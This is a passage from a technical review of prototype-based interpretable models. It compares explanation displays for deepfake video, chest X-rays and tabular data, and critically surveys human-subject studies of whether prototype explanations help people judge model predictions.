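High accuracy on clean photographs doesn't show that a model ignores the squares either. In both experiments with squares, the test photographs had none, so a good score shows that the model can recognise the bird without a square, but not what it would do if one appeared. Proto-RSet has a further weakness here because it evaluates models by their loss on the training photographs, where the squares are still a perfect clue. For this reason, Donnelly and colleagues allowed a 20% rise in loss in the user study instead of the usual 10%.

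A more direct test is to paste the auklet's blue square onto photographs of other species, before and after the correction, and count how many the model classifies as auklets. Neither paper reports this count. The photographs that Bontempelli and colleagues made by pasting birds onto other species' backgrounds would provide the same test for natural backgrounds.

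## Displays for one prediction and for the whole model

In the user study by Donnelly and colleagues, people spent about half an hour looking through pictures of prototypes, and the program then took about two minutes to correct the model, so a better display could save more time than a faster algorithm. Someone who regularly works with a model needs one display for judging a single case, another for inspecting the whole model, and a quick way to switch between them when a prediction looks wrong. Three systems, for video, chest X-rays and tabular data, show how this can work.

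### ProtoExplorer: two screens for deepfake video

*ProtoExplorer* (2024) presents a tool for forensic experts deciding whether a video is a deepfake, meaning that someone used AI to fake a person's face or movements. The tool's model has 40 prototypes. Each represents a pattern in both space and time, because a forged face can look normal in every frame and still move unnaturally.

On the first screen, the expert judges one video by looking at the prototypes it matched. The expert can also filter the predictions by time, which helps when a forger has altered only part of a video. Three altered seconds are only 5% of a one-minute video, and an average over the whole minute could easily hide them.

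The second screen covers the whole model and lets the expert inspect all 40 prototypes and delete or replace any that look meaningless or biased. At ten seconds per prototype, looking through the whole set takes under seven minutes, compared with five and a half hours for a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes.

After each change, the screen immediately shows the effect on accuracy, because the edit leaves the underlying network unchanged and the videos don't have to be run through it again. The program can compute every clip's similarity scores in advance and keep them in a table with 40 columns, one for each prototype. For 10,000 clips, that is only 400,000 numbers. Deleting a prototype removes a column, and the program then refits the last layer, which has at most 80 class weights if the two classes are real and fake. As with Proto-RSet, this fit has a single best answer, and the old weights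 are usually a good starting point. A replacement prototype needs one new column, which the program can fill by comparing the prototype with stored latent patches.

Fast feedback helps an expert avoid harmful deletions, but like Proto-RSet's warning, it can also lead the expert to keep a prototype that has learned a confound. The screen could guard against this by showing accuracy separately for each video source.

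Five experts tried the tool in several rounds, thinking aloud as they worked and answering interview questions. According to *ProtoExplorer*, the sessions confirmed that exploring deepfakes through prototypes is a strong approach, and the feedback led to improvements. Interviewing five experts is a good way to find design flaws, but it can't show whether the tool helps experts catch more deepfakes.

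### XProtoNet: signs of a disease and where they occur

*XProtoNet* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that checks chest X-rays for 14 diseases. The researchers trained and tested it on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The model has three prototypes for each disease, 42 in total, and they remove any that end up with a negative weight.

The main change from ProtoPNet is that a prototype can cover an area of any size. A nodule is a small spot, but a doctor has to see the whole heart to judge whether it is enlarged. For each prototype, one part of the network predicts an occurrence map, which gives every location u in the X-ray a value M(u) between 0 and 1 for how likely the sign is to appear there. Another part computes the usual latent patches F(u). The model combines them into a single vector:

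f = Σ M(u) × F(u)

It then compares f with the prototype using cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so a large area doesn't score higher just because it adds up more patches. The probability of a disease is

p = σ(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃)

where s is a similarity, w is a weight, and σ is the function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Each disease uses only its own prototypes, so one patient can have several diseases.

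The global view shows a radiologist what the model has learned by displaying training X-rays with an outline around each prototype. For an enlarged heart, the outline surrounds almost the whole heart, and for a mass, it surrounds an abnormal spot. Kim and colleagues compare this to a radiologist explaining the common signs of a disease. The radiologist can check these signs against medical knowledge before the model is used on patients.

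In the local view, the radiologist sees one patient's X-ray with the occurrence map over it, the prototype beside it, and the similarity and weight. In one example, the map for a mass covers a large area on the left of the image, which agrees with the dataset's box marking the mass. The two prototypes in the figure have similarities of 0.996 and 0.993, and the model gives a probability of 0.957.

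That display is incomplete in the same way as many ProtoPNet score sheets. The two prototypes in the figure have weights of 0.853 and 1.144 and together add about 1.99 to the total, which alone would give a probability of 0.88. A probability of 0.957 requires a total of about 3.10, so more than a third of it must come from the third prototype, which the figure leaves out. (The weights may be a labelling mistake, because *Supplementary Material for XProtoNet* prints the same pair for nodules.) With only three prototypes per disease, there is little reason to leave one out.

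A radiologist also has to read the map differently from a ProtoPNet heat map. A bright area in XProtoNet is the area the model compared with the prototype, whether or not they matched, while a bright area in ProtoPNet is one that resembles the prototype. The supplement shows patients with and without a disease side by side, and their bright areas are much alike, but their similarity scores differ. One patient without the disease has a similarity of −0.616 and a probability of 0.107, and another has −0.172 and 0.421. The program also divides each map by its own maximum, so even a map with very low values has a bright spot. Without the similarity score next to it, the map could alarm a doctor about a healthy patient.

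The flexible area also improves the diagnoses. Kim and colleagues compared XProtoNet with versions that used fixed patches of three sizes. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The best fixed size averaged 0.792 over the 14 diseases, compared with 0.820 for XProtoNet. In one patient without an enlarged heart, a fixed-patch prototype showed only part of the heart and gave a similarity of 0.775. XProtoNet's prototype showed nearly all of the heart and gave a negative similarity.

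A radiologist who objects to the prototypes in the global view can change them by marking the areas they should come from. Kim and colleagues trained a version whose prototypes had to come from inside the dataset's boxes, and it performed practically the same as the version without this rule (0.850 and 0.849). This is a less drastic correction than deleting a prototype, but someone has to draw the boxes.

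Kim and colleagues judged the views mainly by whether the highlighted areas agreed with such boxes. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that applies ProtoPNet to breast masses, an experienced radiologist instead assessed the prototypes, the activated patches and the global explanations. Judging these separately makes sense because a model can learn a valid sign and then match it to the wrong place in a patient's image.

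### Alike parts: shared reasons in a table of data

In tabular data, each case is a row of values, such as a patient's age, weight and blood glucose, so there are no regions to outline. Karolczak and Stefanowski developed a method that highlights columns instead. They presented it first in *This part looks alike this* (2025) and then in a longer version, *Alike Parts* (May 2026).

These prototypes are whole records from the training data, chosen to summarise an already trained model. In the experiments this model is a random forest, which classifies a record by combining the votes of many decision trees. The forest doesn't use the prototypes to make its predictions, so the explanation is an approximation added afterwards.

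To explain a prediction, the program finds the nearest prototype and looks for features that mattered to the forest's decision in both cases:

1. Calculate how much each feature contributed to the prediction for the record and for the prototype. One way is SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input features.
2. Square each contribution and divide it by the sum of the squares, so that the values for each record add up to 1.
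3. Multiply the record's value for each feature by the prototype's value.
4. Highlight the features whose product is above the average.

The paper gives an example in which the forest predicts the quality of an apple. The numbers under "Apple" and "Prototype" are contributions to the prediction, not measurements of the fruit.

| Feature | Apple | Prototype | Product | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
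| Size | −2.77 | −0.97 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Weight | −1.08 | −0.20 | 0.02 | |
| Sweetness | −1.72 | −3.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Crunchiness | 1.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | |
| Juiciness | 0.19 | −0.52 | 0.00 | |
| Ripeness | 3.65 | 3.16 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Acidity | 0.31 | −0.52 | 0.00 | |

The average product is 0.14, so the program highlights size, sweetness and ripeness. Crunchiness mattered somewhat for this apple but not at all for the prototype, so it isn't a shared reason. The reader can compare three features instead of seven.

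Size may not belong on this list. The products in the table don't follow from the steps above. Applying those steps to the printed contributions gives 0.234 for ripeness, 0.049 for sweetness and 0.013 for size, with an average of 0.042. Size then falls below the average and drops out, while sweetness only just stays in. A display that printed the products, or shaded the features by strength, would show which reasons are borderline.

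Squaring also removes the sign, so the program would highlight sweetness as shared even if it counted strongly in favour of one apple and against the other. The paper treats ignoring the sign as optional, so a reader who sees the highlights needs to know whether the program ignored it.

The name "alike parts" could also mislead people into thinking that the highlighted features have similar values. A highlight means only that a feature was important to both predictions. In an example from a diabetes dataset, the program compares a 36-year-old with a prototype aged 51 and highlights age, along with glucose and a measure of family history, even though the two ages are 15 years apart.

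The program highlights some of a prototype's columns but keeps the others visible. Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that removing the other values could move the prototype to different leaves of the trees, and the forest might even put it in a different class, so the full record has to stay available.

### Choosing a set of records to represent the model

For the global view, the program has to choose a small set of prototypes P that represents the whole dataset. It does so by minimising

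f(P) = Σᵢ min over p in P of [ d(xᵢ, p) + β × fi(xᵢ, p) ]

where xᵢ is a training record. The distance d is small when the two records end up in the same leaves in many of the trees. The overlap fi is the sum of the products from step 3, so it is large when the same features mattered to both predictions. The number β sets how much the overlap counts. With β at zero, the program looks only for records that are close to the rest of the data.

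Suppose one training record can have either of two prototypes, in this invented example:

| Candidate | Distance | Overlap | Cost with β = 0 | Cost with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

A is the better choice by distance alone, but B is better with the extra term because it shares fewer reasons with the record. Karolczak and Stefanowski explain that penalising repeated use of the same features makes the set more varied. In the diabetes data, age became an important feature of at least one prototype only when they added this term. In the apple data, the program highlighted the seven features more evenly with β at 2.5 than at 0.5.

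However, the formula compares records with prototypes, not prototypes with each other, so any variety in the set is a side effect. The formula also works against the local view, which needs a prototype that shares reasons with the record. The experiments are inconclusive because Karolczak and Stefanowski reported in 2025 that the overlap tended to rise with β, the opposite of what the formula should do. Anyone using the method should check the sign in the code.

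The researchers tested whether the prototypes represent the forest by using them to classify new records. Each record gets the class of its nearest prototype, and fidelity is the share of records that the forest assigns to the same class. The table shows the results for G-KM, a selection algorithm that picks the same number of prototypes for each class. The last column gives the result for the best of three simple models (naive Bayes, logistic regression and a decision tree) that the researchers trained to imitate the forest.

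| Dataset | Distance only | With overlap term (better of two versions) | Best simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple quality | 93.2% | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Rain in Australia | 95.6% | 96.3% | 93.2% |
| Breast cancer | 100% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Diabetes | 90.9% | 95.5% | 89.0% |
| Airline passenger satisfaction | 95.2% | 95.2% | 91.3% |
| Wine quality | 79.8% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Across all three selection algorithms and six datasets, the overlap term improves fidelity in 10 of 18 comparisons, makes no difference in four and lowers it in four. These counts use the better result from two ways of measuring importance in each comparison. With Tree SHAP alone, the term improves fidelity in seven comparisons and lowers it in eight. With Tree Interpreter alone, it improves fidelity in eight and lowers it in seven. The researchers also picked the settings that gave the highest fidelity on the test data,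 which makes all the prototype results look somewhat better than they would on new data. Overall, the term seems to do little harm to fidelity on average. The 2026 paper leaves it to future user studies to test whether the term gives people better explanations.

### The case for prototypes in tabular work

In *Overlooked and Underutilized* (November 2026), Karolczak and Stefanowski made a broader argument for prototypes. Most explanations of tabular models are lists of feature importances, so the reader has to weigh dozens of numbers against each other. People more naturally judge a case by comparing it with a typical one, as a doctor compares a patient with the typical picture of a disease. A prototype therefore suits a quick first check, and the reader can turn to the numbers when something looks odd.

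Whole records are only a partial solution because nobody can take in a row of 500 columns at a glance. For tables, Karolczak and Stefanowski would prefer prototypical parts, which they define as a few features with limits on their values. One of their examples is a luxury property that covers at least 250 square metres, is at most 2 km from the centre, and was built in 2020 or later. Such parts can also expose a bad rule. If a financial risk model relies on a range of applicant ID numbers combined with the time of day, a reader can see immediately that something is wrong.

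Alike parts only partly meet this standard. The same paper criticises another method for identifying which features matter without giving the values that matter, and highlighted columns have the same limitation. Models that learn parts with value limits are still rare, partly because columns have no natural neighbours. A network can crop a patch of neighbouring pixels from a photograph, but nothing in a spreadsheet indicates that area and distance belong together.

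Karolczak and Stefanowski expect a poor match between a case and its prototype to make people stop and think. A good match could equally reassure people too much. Both researchers acknowledge that the claimed benefits are largely unproven in demanding real settings.

Real records also create a privacy problem. A bank that explains a refusal by showing another customer's finances may reveal who that customer is. X-rays and videos of faces raise the same concern. Synthetic records would protect people better, but prototypes are convincing partly because they are real cases.

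### Choosing a layout

The three systems give the reader quite different things to look at:

| | ProtoExplorer | XProtoNet | Alike parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A pattern in a video | An area of an X-ray | A whole record |
| One prediction | Matched prototypes, with a time filter | A map of where the sign may be, with similarity and weight | The record beside its nearest prototype, with shared reasons highlighted |
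| Whole model | A screen for inspecting and editing 40 prototypes | Outlined signs of each disease | A grid of prototypes and features |

Showing one patch per prototype keeps an explanation short, but viewers who saw the several patches of *This Looks Like Those* were better at working out which class the model had chosen. Several patches take up more space, and ten prototypes with ten patches each fill a page with 100 pictures. An interactive display can show one patch at first and open the full row when the reader clicks on it. In print, three or four patches per prototype are probably a reasonable compromise.

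The two views should also crop their pictures the same way. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compares three models on mammograms. It crops the ProtoPNet pictures at the 99.9th percentile of the activation map when explaining single cases, but uses 130-by-130-pixel squares for every model in the global view. The fixed size makes the models easier to compare, but a reader may not recognise a prototype from one view in the other. The global view also shows only eight "reasonable looking" prototypes per model, although an auditor mostly needs to see the others.

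**Box or heat map.** Boxes are easy to read, but they work badly when the evidence is spread out. *This actually looks like that* (2024) tried the usual 95th-percentile box on retinal images, and it surrounded nearly the whole retina for every prototype. The paper calls these boxes unfaithful to the model. Its own model, Proto-BagNet, has small receptive fields, so a box the size of the receptive field contains every pixel that could have affected the match.

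A pixel-level heat map can be more faithful, but it has no clear edge to crop along. *Keep the Faith* (2023) uses such maps, so it does not crop the images. Its layout has six panels for each prototype: the test image and the training image, each shown plain, with ProtoPNet's map, and with the new map. This is useful for a researcher comparing methods, but a doctor checking ten prototypes would have to look at 60 panels. For everyday use, two images with the more faithful map would be enough, provided the reader could switch the map off to see the image underneath.

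A ranked list suits a single prediction because the reader wants to see the largest contributions first. It suits a whole model less well because two near-duplicates may rank 3rd and 30th, and a reader is unlikely to connect them. A two-dimensional map can place similar prototypes side by side, so that duplicates form clusters. But reducing vectors of 128 numbers to two dimensions distorts the distances between them, and vectors aren't always the right thing to compare, as ProtoPShare's bright-belly example showed. A cluster is therefore a good place to start looking for duplicates, but it doesn't prove that the prototypes in it are duplicates.

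Karolczak and Stefanowski use a grid, with a column for each prototype and a row for each feature. The size of each circle shows how important the feature is, and a grey background marks the ones the program highlights. Empty rows reveal features that no prototype relies on, and similar columns reveal repetition. The grid works well for a few dozen prototypes and features. For 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, it would have 400,000 cells, and the reader would need a way to filter them.

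### From a doubtful prediction to the prototype and back

Suppose a forensic expert sees that the model has called a genuine interview a deepfake. In a well-connected display, the investigation could go like this:

1. On the screen for one video, the expert sorts the matches by their points towards "fake" and selects the largest.
2. The display opens that prototype's row of best matches, together with its class weights and how often the model uses it.
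3. The row shows the edge of a microphone in most of the clips, so the expert looks for other prototypes that match the same thing.
4. The expert deletes or replaces them, and the program refits the last layer.
5. The display returns to the interview, with the old and new scores side by side, and lists other videos whose predictions have changed.

The last step is easy to leave out, but it matters because overall accuracy could stay the same while the interview is still misclassified, or while the model fixes this video and gets another one wrong. Donnelly and colleagues show this kind of comparison for a photograph of a least auklet, with the score sheets before and after a deletion. The deletion changed the weights of the least auklet's prototypes. It also slightly changed the weights of the prototypes for the second-place species, the parakeet auklet, which a reader who looked only at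 the winning species would miss.

Sometimes the row shows that a prototype is mixed, but deleting it would lose something useful. *Personalized Interpretability* has an interface for splitting such prototypes. The user first decides whether the prototype is inconsistent. If it is, the user labels each of its patches as concept A or concept B, and the program splits the prototype in two. The user then judges whether each new prototype is more consistent than the original. To connect the split to a single prediction, the display would only have to mark which of the two new prototypes the photograph matches.

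For a table, the equivalent of a row of patches is the list of records that share a nearest prototype. If a 36-year-old's prediction seems wrong because the prototype is 51, the reader can check whether the other people in the group are closer to 36 or 51. If most are around 50, that suggests this person is an unusual case and the prototype is a poor guide to the prediction. Karolczak and Stefanowski would also let readers change values, which a printed table can't do. For example, a reader could set the age to 51 to see whether the forest's answer changes.

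## What experiments with people have found

Most controlled studies of prototype explanations test the local analysis. People see the explanation of one prediction, then say whether they believe it or guess what the model predicted. Few studies test the global analysis by showing people prototypes without any particular input and asking what the model has learned or where it will fail.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

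Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations). The HIVE tasks work for several kinds of explanation, so the researchers could also test GradCAM and BagNet, two heat-map methods without prototypes. They recruited 50 people online for each study, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The results below are all for bird photographs. The researchers hid the species names so people had to rely on the explanations.

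Both main tasks test the local analysis. In the agreement task, a participant sees one prediction with its explanation and judges whether the prediction is right. In the distinction task, the participant sees explanations for four different species and picks the right one. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

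| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people tend to accept an answer when they see reasons for it.

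ProtoPNet's explanations helped a little, because people believed right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For ProtoTree the difference was only 3 points. Even 20 points is not much use in practice. If people reacted at these rates to a ProtoPNet that is right 79% of the time, 84% of the predictions they believed would be right, which is only slightly better than believing everything. They would reject about 31% of all predictions, and more than two-thirds of those would be right.

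The distinction task can't show whether prototypes help people catch errors, because the researchers tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree only on photographs that the models had classified correctly. They tested the heat-map methods on misclassified photographs too, where GradCAM's score fell from 71.2% to 26.4%, about the same as guessing.

The researchers also greatly simplified the prototype explanations. Participants evaluating ProtoPNet saw the matching regions but not the scores and weights. Those evaluating ProtoTree judged only the last two forks in the distinction task, because the full path had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. They understood how a decision tree works, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple example correctly. Their difficulty was probably judging whether the bird in the photograph had the part shown in the prototype.

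Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, so the two were practically unrelated. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value means agreement, and neither was statistically significant. The p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are consistent with only ten data points, perhaps one for each of the ten prototypes in an explanation. The ProtoPNet result is inconclusive, since a correlation of −0.52 might well have been significant with more data.

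People still liked having explanations. Across all the studies, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one such as driving. This preference is a poor guide to usefulness, since the same people could not reliably use the explanations to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. They rated their own understanding slightly lower after seeing how they had done.

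### The picture, the match and the decision

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected to several parts of HIVE's design. The study covered only two prototype models and one dataset. Participants gave ratings on a scale, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each point means. Its boxes can include a bird even when the heat map highlights only the background. It also grouped ProtoPNet's prototypes by species and hid their scores, although the model uses all the scores together. The objection to scales is fair for the similarity ratings, but it applies less to the distinction task, which has a right answer.

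Their own study tests separately whether a prototype's picture is clear, whether it resembles the region it matches, and whether a person can follow the decision. They trained six prototype models on birds, cars and a set of seven classes of cats, dogs and related animals. As a baseline, they added ACE, which finds recurring image parts without classifying anything. They outlined the area where the heat map was above 70% instead of drawing a box. Online workers had to pass a qualifying test before taking part.

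For the first two questions, workers compared examples from two methods. In one version they had to choose one, and in the other they could also answer "both" or "none". The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose each method.

| Model | Picture preferred | Picture acceptable | Match preferred | Match acceptable | Decision guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.3% | 95.2% | 71.9% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
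| ProtoTree | 63.6% | 89.6% | 51.9% | 35.0% | |
| ProtoPNet | 51.7% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 47.4% | 61.1% | 48.3% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| SPARROW | 38.7% | 51.8% | 43.9% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.0% | 60.3% | 46.1% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 37.6% | 53.3% | 22.6% | 30.6% | |

This test belongs to the global analysis because workers judged prototypes without an input, though they saw only one picture of each. They checked whether the marked region contained identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. A patch of twigs fails, but a prototype that mixes several features can pass if the one picture shown is clear. That may be why ProtoTree ranks second here despite having the lowest purity and consistency in automatic tests.

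The second test is local and measures how well a prototype matches the image region it is paired with. No model does well on it. Even for TesNet, workers found the two similar only 43% of the time. These were the most important prototypes for each prediction, so weak matches among less important prototypes can't explain the result. Some mismatches may occur because the outlines follow the heat map, which can be in the wrong place. Even so, the workers' judgment is the relevant one for anyone who has to read such a display.

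In the third test, which is also local, Davoodi and colleagues showed workers the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph, each with its relative score and a number that stood for its class. The workers guessed which class the model had chosen. They were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet but 49% for ProtoPool, whose prototypes belong to several classes.

These figures look much better than HIVE's, but the task is easier. A worker who ignores the pictures can usually find the answer by looking for the number that appears most often near the top of the list. The result shows that people can follow a sum of scores, but it is little evidence of whether they understand the prototypes. Following the sum also doesn't help them decide whether the model is right.

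The researchers also kept only photographs for which the model gave the same answer using its ten strongest prototypes alone. Most of ProtoPNet's bird predictions passed this filter, but only 12% of ProtoPool's did. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, ProtoPool gave its original answer for 39% of photographs. The score of 49% therefore comes from the cases most favourable to ProtoPool, and a typical prediction would be harder to follow.

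### Seven prototypes for seven classes

While preparing the study, Davoodi and colleagues found that a TesNet with seven prototypes, one for each class of animal, reached about 88% accuracy. Its explanations were very short, but the regions its prototypes matched had very little similarity to the prototypes.

A classifier only needs each photograph to be more similar to the right prototype than to the others. Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.3 to the fox prototype and at most 0.2 to the other six. The model correctly predicts a fox, although 0.3 may be a poor match. If a class has only one prototype, the same vector has to match faces, tails and paws, so many of its matches will probably look wrong to a person.

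The number of prototypes alone is not enough to judge a model. A developer who reduces it should check whether people still see the resemblance between each prototype and its match, because accuracy can stay high even when they don't. Davoodi and colleagues advise looking at all the top prototypes for a decision, since a clear first match can be followed by several poor ones, or the reverse.

### Ratings and chosen examples in later studies

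Later tests of the local analysis mostly repeat one of these tasks. *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to networks that are already trained, asked people whether a prediction was right and how sure they were. As in HIVE, participants had trouble recognising wrong predictions. In a second task, they saw explanations for the model's two leading classes and did better than chance at picking the one the model had chosen. The two results are consistent, because an explanation can make the model's choice clear without showing that the choice is a mistake.

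Other studies rely on ratings. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, a radiologist rated explanations of breast masses that showed the two most strongly matching prototypes. She found them satisfying for 89% of the masses that the model classified as malignant, but for 50% of those it classified as benign. Developers can use such ratings to find which explanations need work. But a satisfied radiologist may still accept a wrong diagnosis, and one person's ratings aren't enough to predict how others would react.

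*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) applies prototypes to electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The model learns its prototypes from unlabelled recordings and then assigns them to diagnoses. Evaluators judged both its prototypes and its explanations more favourably than those of models that learned from labels throughout, so the study covers part of both global and local analysis. It compares how good people find the explanations, but does not show whether the explanations help anyone read a recording more accurately.

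Results also depend on which examples participants see. *ProDG* (2026), a method that generates images to serve as prototypes, had participants evaluate three examples from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and three from CUB. They rated similarity and coherence from 1 to 5 and chose which of two explanations fitted an image better. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet. But with only three images per dataset, one unusually clear or confusing example can change the result, however many people take part.

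In studies with birds, most people can see whether two patches both show a wing, but few know which wing markings separate one sparrow from another. A birdwatcher might notice that the eye stripe is wrong for the species and reject a prediction that a layperson accepts. HIVE's results may therefore underestimate how often experts would reject wrong predictions. They could also overestimate how often wrong predictions would be rejected in everyday use, where people are less likely to examine every match.

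### Ten clinicians and a ProtoPNet

Evidence from experts is scarce. Le and colleagues found that of the 26 core medical studies with part- or case-based explanations, only two tested the explanations with people. One had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert. Only the other measured how clinicians perform with and without the explanations.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They adapted ProtoPNet to choose among 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. They also removed small class weights, so that four prototypes could account for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, compared with 42% before, which made the explanations far more complete than a typical ProtoPNet figure.

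Each clinician judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked without the model in the first stage, saw its prediction in the second, and saw both the prediction and the explanation in the third. This design tests the local analysis and separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

| Information available | Average error |
|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days |
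| Image and prediction | 15.7 days |
| Image, prediction and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The prediction helped a lot. Adding the explanation brought a further improvement of 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. Six clinicians did better with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these individual changes runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days, so the study is too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The study also had no comparison group that did the third stage without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

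The clinicians' confidence rose slightly at each stage, but explanations didn't significantly change how much they trusted the model or how closely they followed it. In the third stage, they were about twice as likely to ignore the model when it was more accurate as to follow it when it was less accurate. This is the opposite of the misplaced trust in HIVE. The task probably explains the result, because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so they had more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. Copying the model's answers would have been more accurate than the average clinician in every stage.

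Participants' comments suggest why the explanations helped some people and not others. One clinician, whose error fell by 7.1 days, said the explanations showed which area the model was looking at. Another wrote that "the heat maps and boxes often bore no relationship to the test image". A third, whose error rose by 4.4 days, lost interest in the model's predictions and stopped revealing them.

Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more, but Nicolson and colleagues found no characteristic, such as age or experience, that predicted in advance who would benefit. They suspect a mismatch with normal practice, since sonographers usually measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart. This mismatch also limits the result, because the participants were experts in ultrasound but had no training in judging gestational age by eye.

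### Prototypes without a prediction

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test that comes closer to the global analysis. Fifteen people saw the prototypes of a class and tried to pick the class from ten everyday options, such as a snowmobile. Participants were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree.

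The difference arises largely because ProtoPNet's pictures show the class itself, sometimes the entire snowmobile, while ProtoTree's can show any class. A high score in this game therefore doesn't mean people understood what the model responds to. The participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also asked which prototypes were redundant, but the answers are ambiguous because people may have marked a meaningless picture as non-redundant.

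In 2026, Pardyl and colleagues introduced a better test of understanding. They showed 120 people the top patches of one prototype and a new image with four marked regions, then asked which region the model would assign to the prototype. Participants could also answer "none of the above". The task covers both global and local analysis, because people have to work out what the prototype means from its top patches and then apply that meaning to a new image. They don't need to know anything about species, and the model's own assignment determines the correct answer.

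| Model | All images | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |

CFM finds its concepts in a network trained on images and text. With all three models, people did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, so a row of patches does give them some idea of what a prototype will match. With the best model, people were still wrong about 31% of the time.

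The same participants also rated how consistent the prototypes looked. On PartImageNet, they gave all three models similarly low ratings, although they were far more accurate with DisParQ's prototypes than with the others. Ratings alone would not have shown this difference in accuracy.

Pardyl and colleagues chose the prototypes for this study by picking random test images and taking one of the four most important prototypes for each prediction. This favours prototypes that the model uses often, so rare ones would probably not appear. Each participant also saw only seven prototypes per model in this task, too few to reveal duplicates or give an idea of the model as a whole.

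Studies that cover all of a model's prototypes tend not to ask people to predict what the model will do. In *Tell me why*, evaluators looked at all 77 prototypes of a model, with 50 images for each. The images were chosen at random from those where the prototype had contributed to a prediction, which is a harder test than using the ten best matches. One prototype showed a bird's breast in every image, and another showed people in 82%. The review also revealed a prototype that responded to text in the photographs, such as a signature. A global analysis should uncover this kind of fault, but the study measured how consistent the prototypes were, not whether people could foresee the errors they cause.

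Two studies asked people to find faults directly. Donnelly and colleagues had participants look for coloured squares, which are much easier to recognise than a natural confound. *Personalized Interpretability* showed users only the ten prototypes that a program had ranked as most inconsistent, so users did not have to search through all the prototypes themselves.

The nearest thing to a test of whether prototypes help people predict a model's behavior comes from outside image classification. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an AI agent that drives a simulated racing car, with prototypes representing its different actions. One group of 25 people saw the prototypes, and another group of 25 saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate the agent's failures but didn't make them more confident overall. The comparison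 group makes this stronger evidence than most studies provide, but a prototype for each action is far less to take in than 2,000 prototypes of bird parts.

Research on prototype models has focused on building them. Of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues surveyed, 45 present methods and only three are analyses. None of the image-classification studies described here showed people a model's full set of prototypes and asked them to predict its mistakes on new photographs. Such an experiment could show one group the prototypes and another only the model's accuracy for each class, then ask both groups to predict which photographs the model would get wrong.
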